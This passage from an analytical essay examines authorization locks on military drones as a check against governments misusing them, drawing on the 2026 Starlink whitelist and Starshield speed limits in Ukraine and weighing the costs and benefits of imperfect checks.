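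The rule works worst for an invaded country. Most of Ukraine's front runs through Ukraine, so the rule would disable Ukrainian drones where Russia jams them. The approvers could allow offline use in a strip along the front, for perhaps a week at a time. A strip 25 kilometres deep along the roughly 1,200-kilometre front would cover 30,000 km², or about 5% of the country, and the live check would still apply everywhere else.

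The strip doesn't help with interceptors, which have to defend cities far behind the front. Interceptors could keep offline authority everywhere if it covered only fast targets in the air, since that permission is of little use against a crowd. The strip also doesn't help if the invader captures the approvers. A country would need to choose substitute approvers before the war and have them somewhere safe, perhaps abroad.

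A drone whose navigation error may reach 3.5 kilometres can't determine which side of a border it is on when it is within that distance of it. If it holds fire whenever its position is uncertain, the enemy can safely keep artillery in a strip 3.5 kilometres deep. If it fires anyway, people in its own side's border towns lose the protection of the live check.

A government could also falsify the drone's position. To use the offline rules in a capital 300 kilometres from the border, it would have to shift the drone's calculated position by at least 300 kilometres. A drone that tracks its own movements could notice such a jump in a satellite signal, but a false starting point loaded before take-off, or an altered map, would be much harder to notice. The approvers should therefore sign the border line, which also prevents a government from redrawing it around a rebellious province. But they can't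 sign the drone's position, and the government's technicians maintain the equipment that calculates it.

### The Starlink cutoffs in Ukraine

A location-based limit on satellite links already affects weapons in Ukraine. In 2026, Russia and then Ukraine lost some or all of a Starlink service that its drones relied on.

Russia's case began when Ukraine's government and SpaceX set up a "whitelist" that let only registered Starlink terminals connect in Ukraine. According to UNN's *Ukraine launches Starlink "whitelist" in response to Russian use of terminals*, civilians registered at a government service centre, while soldiers used a secure military channel. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, called the whitelist the only technical solution to Russian drones that carried terminals.

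It took effect within hours. The Kyiv Independent's *Starlink ‘catastrophe’ for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line* reports that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, shared the registration guide shortly before 3 a.m. on 5 February, and that Russian users then complained of mass disconnections. Kent, Vlasova and colleagues (2026) report in *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine have been ‘cut off’* that by that evening a source at Ukraine's General Staff had claimed that all Russian terminals along the front were off.

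Ukrainian officials called the cutoff a catastrophe for Russia, but several Ukrainian commanders saw less effect. One told The Kyiv Independent that Russian assaults had slowed but not stopped, and another had noticed no change. A drone operator expected the cutoff to "only buy us a few weeks".

After losing Starlink, Russian units fell back on radios. *Russian forces thrown into communications chaos after Starlink cutoff* (Thubron, 2026) lists fibre-optic cables, Wi-Fi bridges and radio modems as alternatives, none of which matches Starlink's speed and convenience. Russia also advertised for civilians in Ukraine who would register terminals in their own names. An approver's list of weapons has the same weakness as a register of terminals, because a signature proves that a device is on the list but not who is using it.

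The whitelist also cut off some of Ukraine's own soldiers. Kent and colleagues cite an officer's online post saying that two of her combat positions had lost communications. At first, the operators updated the list only once a day, according to UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working* (2026), so a unit that registered late had to wait for the next update.

Many of Ukraine's medium-range drones and interceptors use Starshield, a military version of Starlink that SpaceX provides under contracts with the US government. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that on 14 October, drones began to lose their connections above 160 kilometres per hour, and several operations failed. The speed limit fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres per hour the next day and rose again a day later. The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone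 warfare vulnerability* (2026) dates the recovery to 24 October, when Ukraine's defence ministry reported connections at over 400 kilometres per hour.

The limit soon returned, and drone units have faced a cap of 100 miles (about 160 kilometres) per hour since 10 November, according to Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*. In a 12 November post reproduced in Digi24's *Starlink se confruntă din nou cu restricții în Ucraina* (2026), President Zelensky blamed the cap for Russian strikes that interceptors were too slow to stop. He also described disruption along the whole front and in occupied areas. By 27 November, a senior member of the military had said the cap applied only over Russian-occupied territory, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*. Ukraine's foreign minister confirmed on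 2 December that limits remained, according to UA.News' *Sybiga Announced Speed Limits for Starlink in Ukraine*.

Nobody has accepted responsibility for the limits on Ukraine's use of Starshield. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* attributes the claim in its title to two American officials and a Western one, but a senior American official denied that the president had made any such request. Musk said that the US military or the president decides on Starshield's limits, but Mint reports that Musk himself ordered the October limits. In November, Zelensky said SpaceX had denied that any restrictions were in place and had blamed a technical issue, an explanation he didn't believe (Cook, 2026, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*).

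Ukrainian pilots have adapted partly by flying slowly, which makes their drones easier to shoot down. UA.News' *Starshield's speed restrictions are hampering the operations of Ukrainian drones* describes units that relay signals from drone to drone, use mobile networks or buy service from HiSky, an Israeli satellite provider. The relays need expensive equipment and delay the video, and Russia can jam the mobile networks more easily. Many drones must also go back to the factory before they can use another system. In Telegraf's *Starshield знову обмежили*, the volunteer fundraiser Serhii Sternenko claims that drones with a different link hit a Russian drone base on a day when no Starlink drone could reach it. A planned Ukrainian network would need at least 100 satellites and has one test satellite in orbit so far.

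Both cutoffs show that an outside party can weaken thousands of weapons within a day without touching them, and that an army can recover by finding another radio link. An authorization check would be harder to get around, because the lock is at the firing circuit and a new radio doesn't open it. But Russia had no power over SpaceX and Ukraine couldn't give orders to Washington, whereas a government that turns on its own people could arrest whoever runs the authorization service.

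The October limits also give reason to be careful about who holds such a power. They came while Washington was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian refineries, although a link between the two is unproven. Approvers who can disable an army can use that power to bargain over something else, and if they do so in secret, nobody can hold them to account.

### Whether imperfect checks are worth having

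Every check in the five designs can fail against a determined government, so the case for them depends on what they do before they fail, such as delaying the government's use of the weapons. In Seoul, two and a half hours were enough for 190 legislators to reach the chamber and vote. Soldiers and officials who are waiting to see who wins may also decide differently if the drones stay grounded for the first day.

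A check also increases the number of people the government needs. An obedient drone unit is no longer enough, because the government also needs approvers who give in, or a supplier of replacement circuits and technicians to fit them. If each of the 200 technicians has a 1% chance of warning somebody beforehand, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. This calculation assumes that they act independently, which they wouldn't, since a government would pick loyal technicians and watch them. Even so, a plot that requires a workshop to replace circuits is harder to hide than one that requires only an order.

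If the government loses, the check leaves evidence for a trial. A signed refusal shows that the leaders knew they had no approval, and sealed records could show which drones fired afterwards. An officer who replaced a firing circuit can't easily claim that he misunderstood his orders.

However, a check can make people feel safer than they are. The drones may replace soldiers who could have refused an order, as members of an elite KGB unit did in August 1991 when they were told to storm the Russian parliament. Suppose a legislature would never have let the government replace 20,000 soldiers with 10,000 drones that lacked a check, but agrees because the drones have one. If the government then removes the check, the country is worse off than if nobody had invented the check.

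Checks can also cause a country to lose battles. The Starshield limits didn't lock any weapon, yet Ukrainian sources told The Kyiv Independent of cancelled missions and extremely high drone losses. A lock that stopped jammed drones would presumably cause greater losses. If a country loses a war because its weapons couldn't get authorization, the occupier won't seek approval from that country's court or legislature either.

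The danger of losing battles is a good reason not to require live approval at the front, but it barely applies to a lock on drones stationed around the capital, where links are good and there is no enemy army to fight. The more serious objection there is that people may trust a lock the government can defeat. A legislature can reduce that risk by also limiting the number of armed drones near cities. If the limit is 500 and the government defeats the lock, it initially has 500 usable drones in the capital instead of 10,000.
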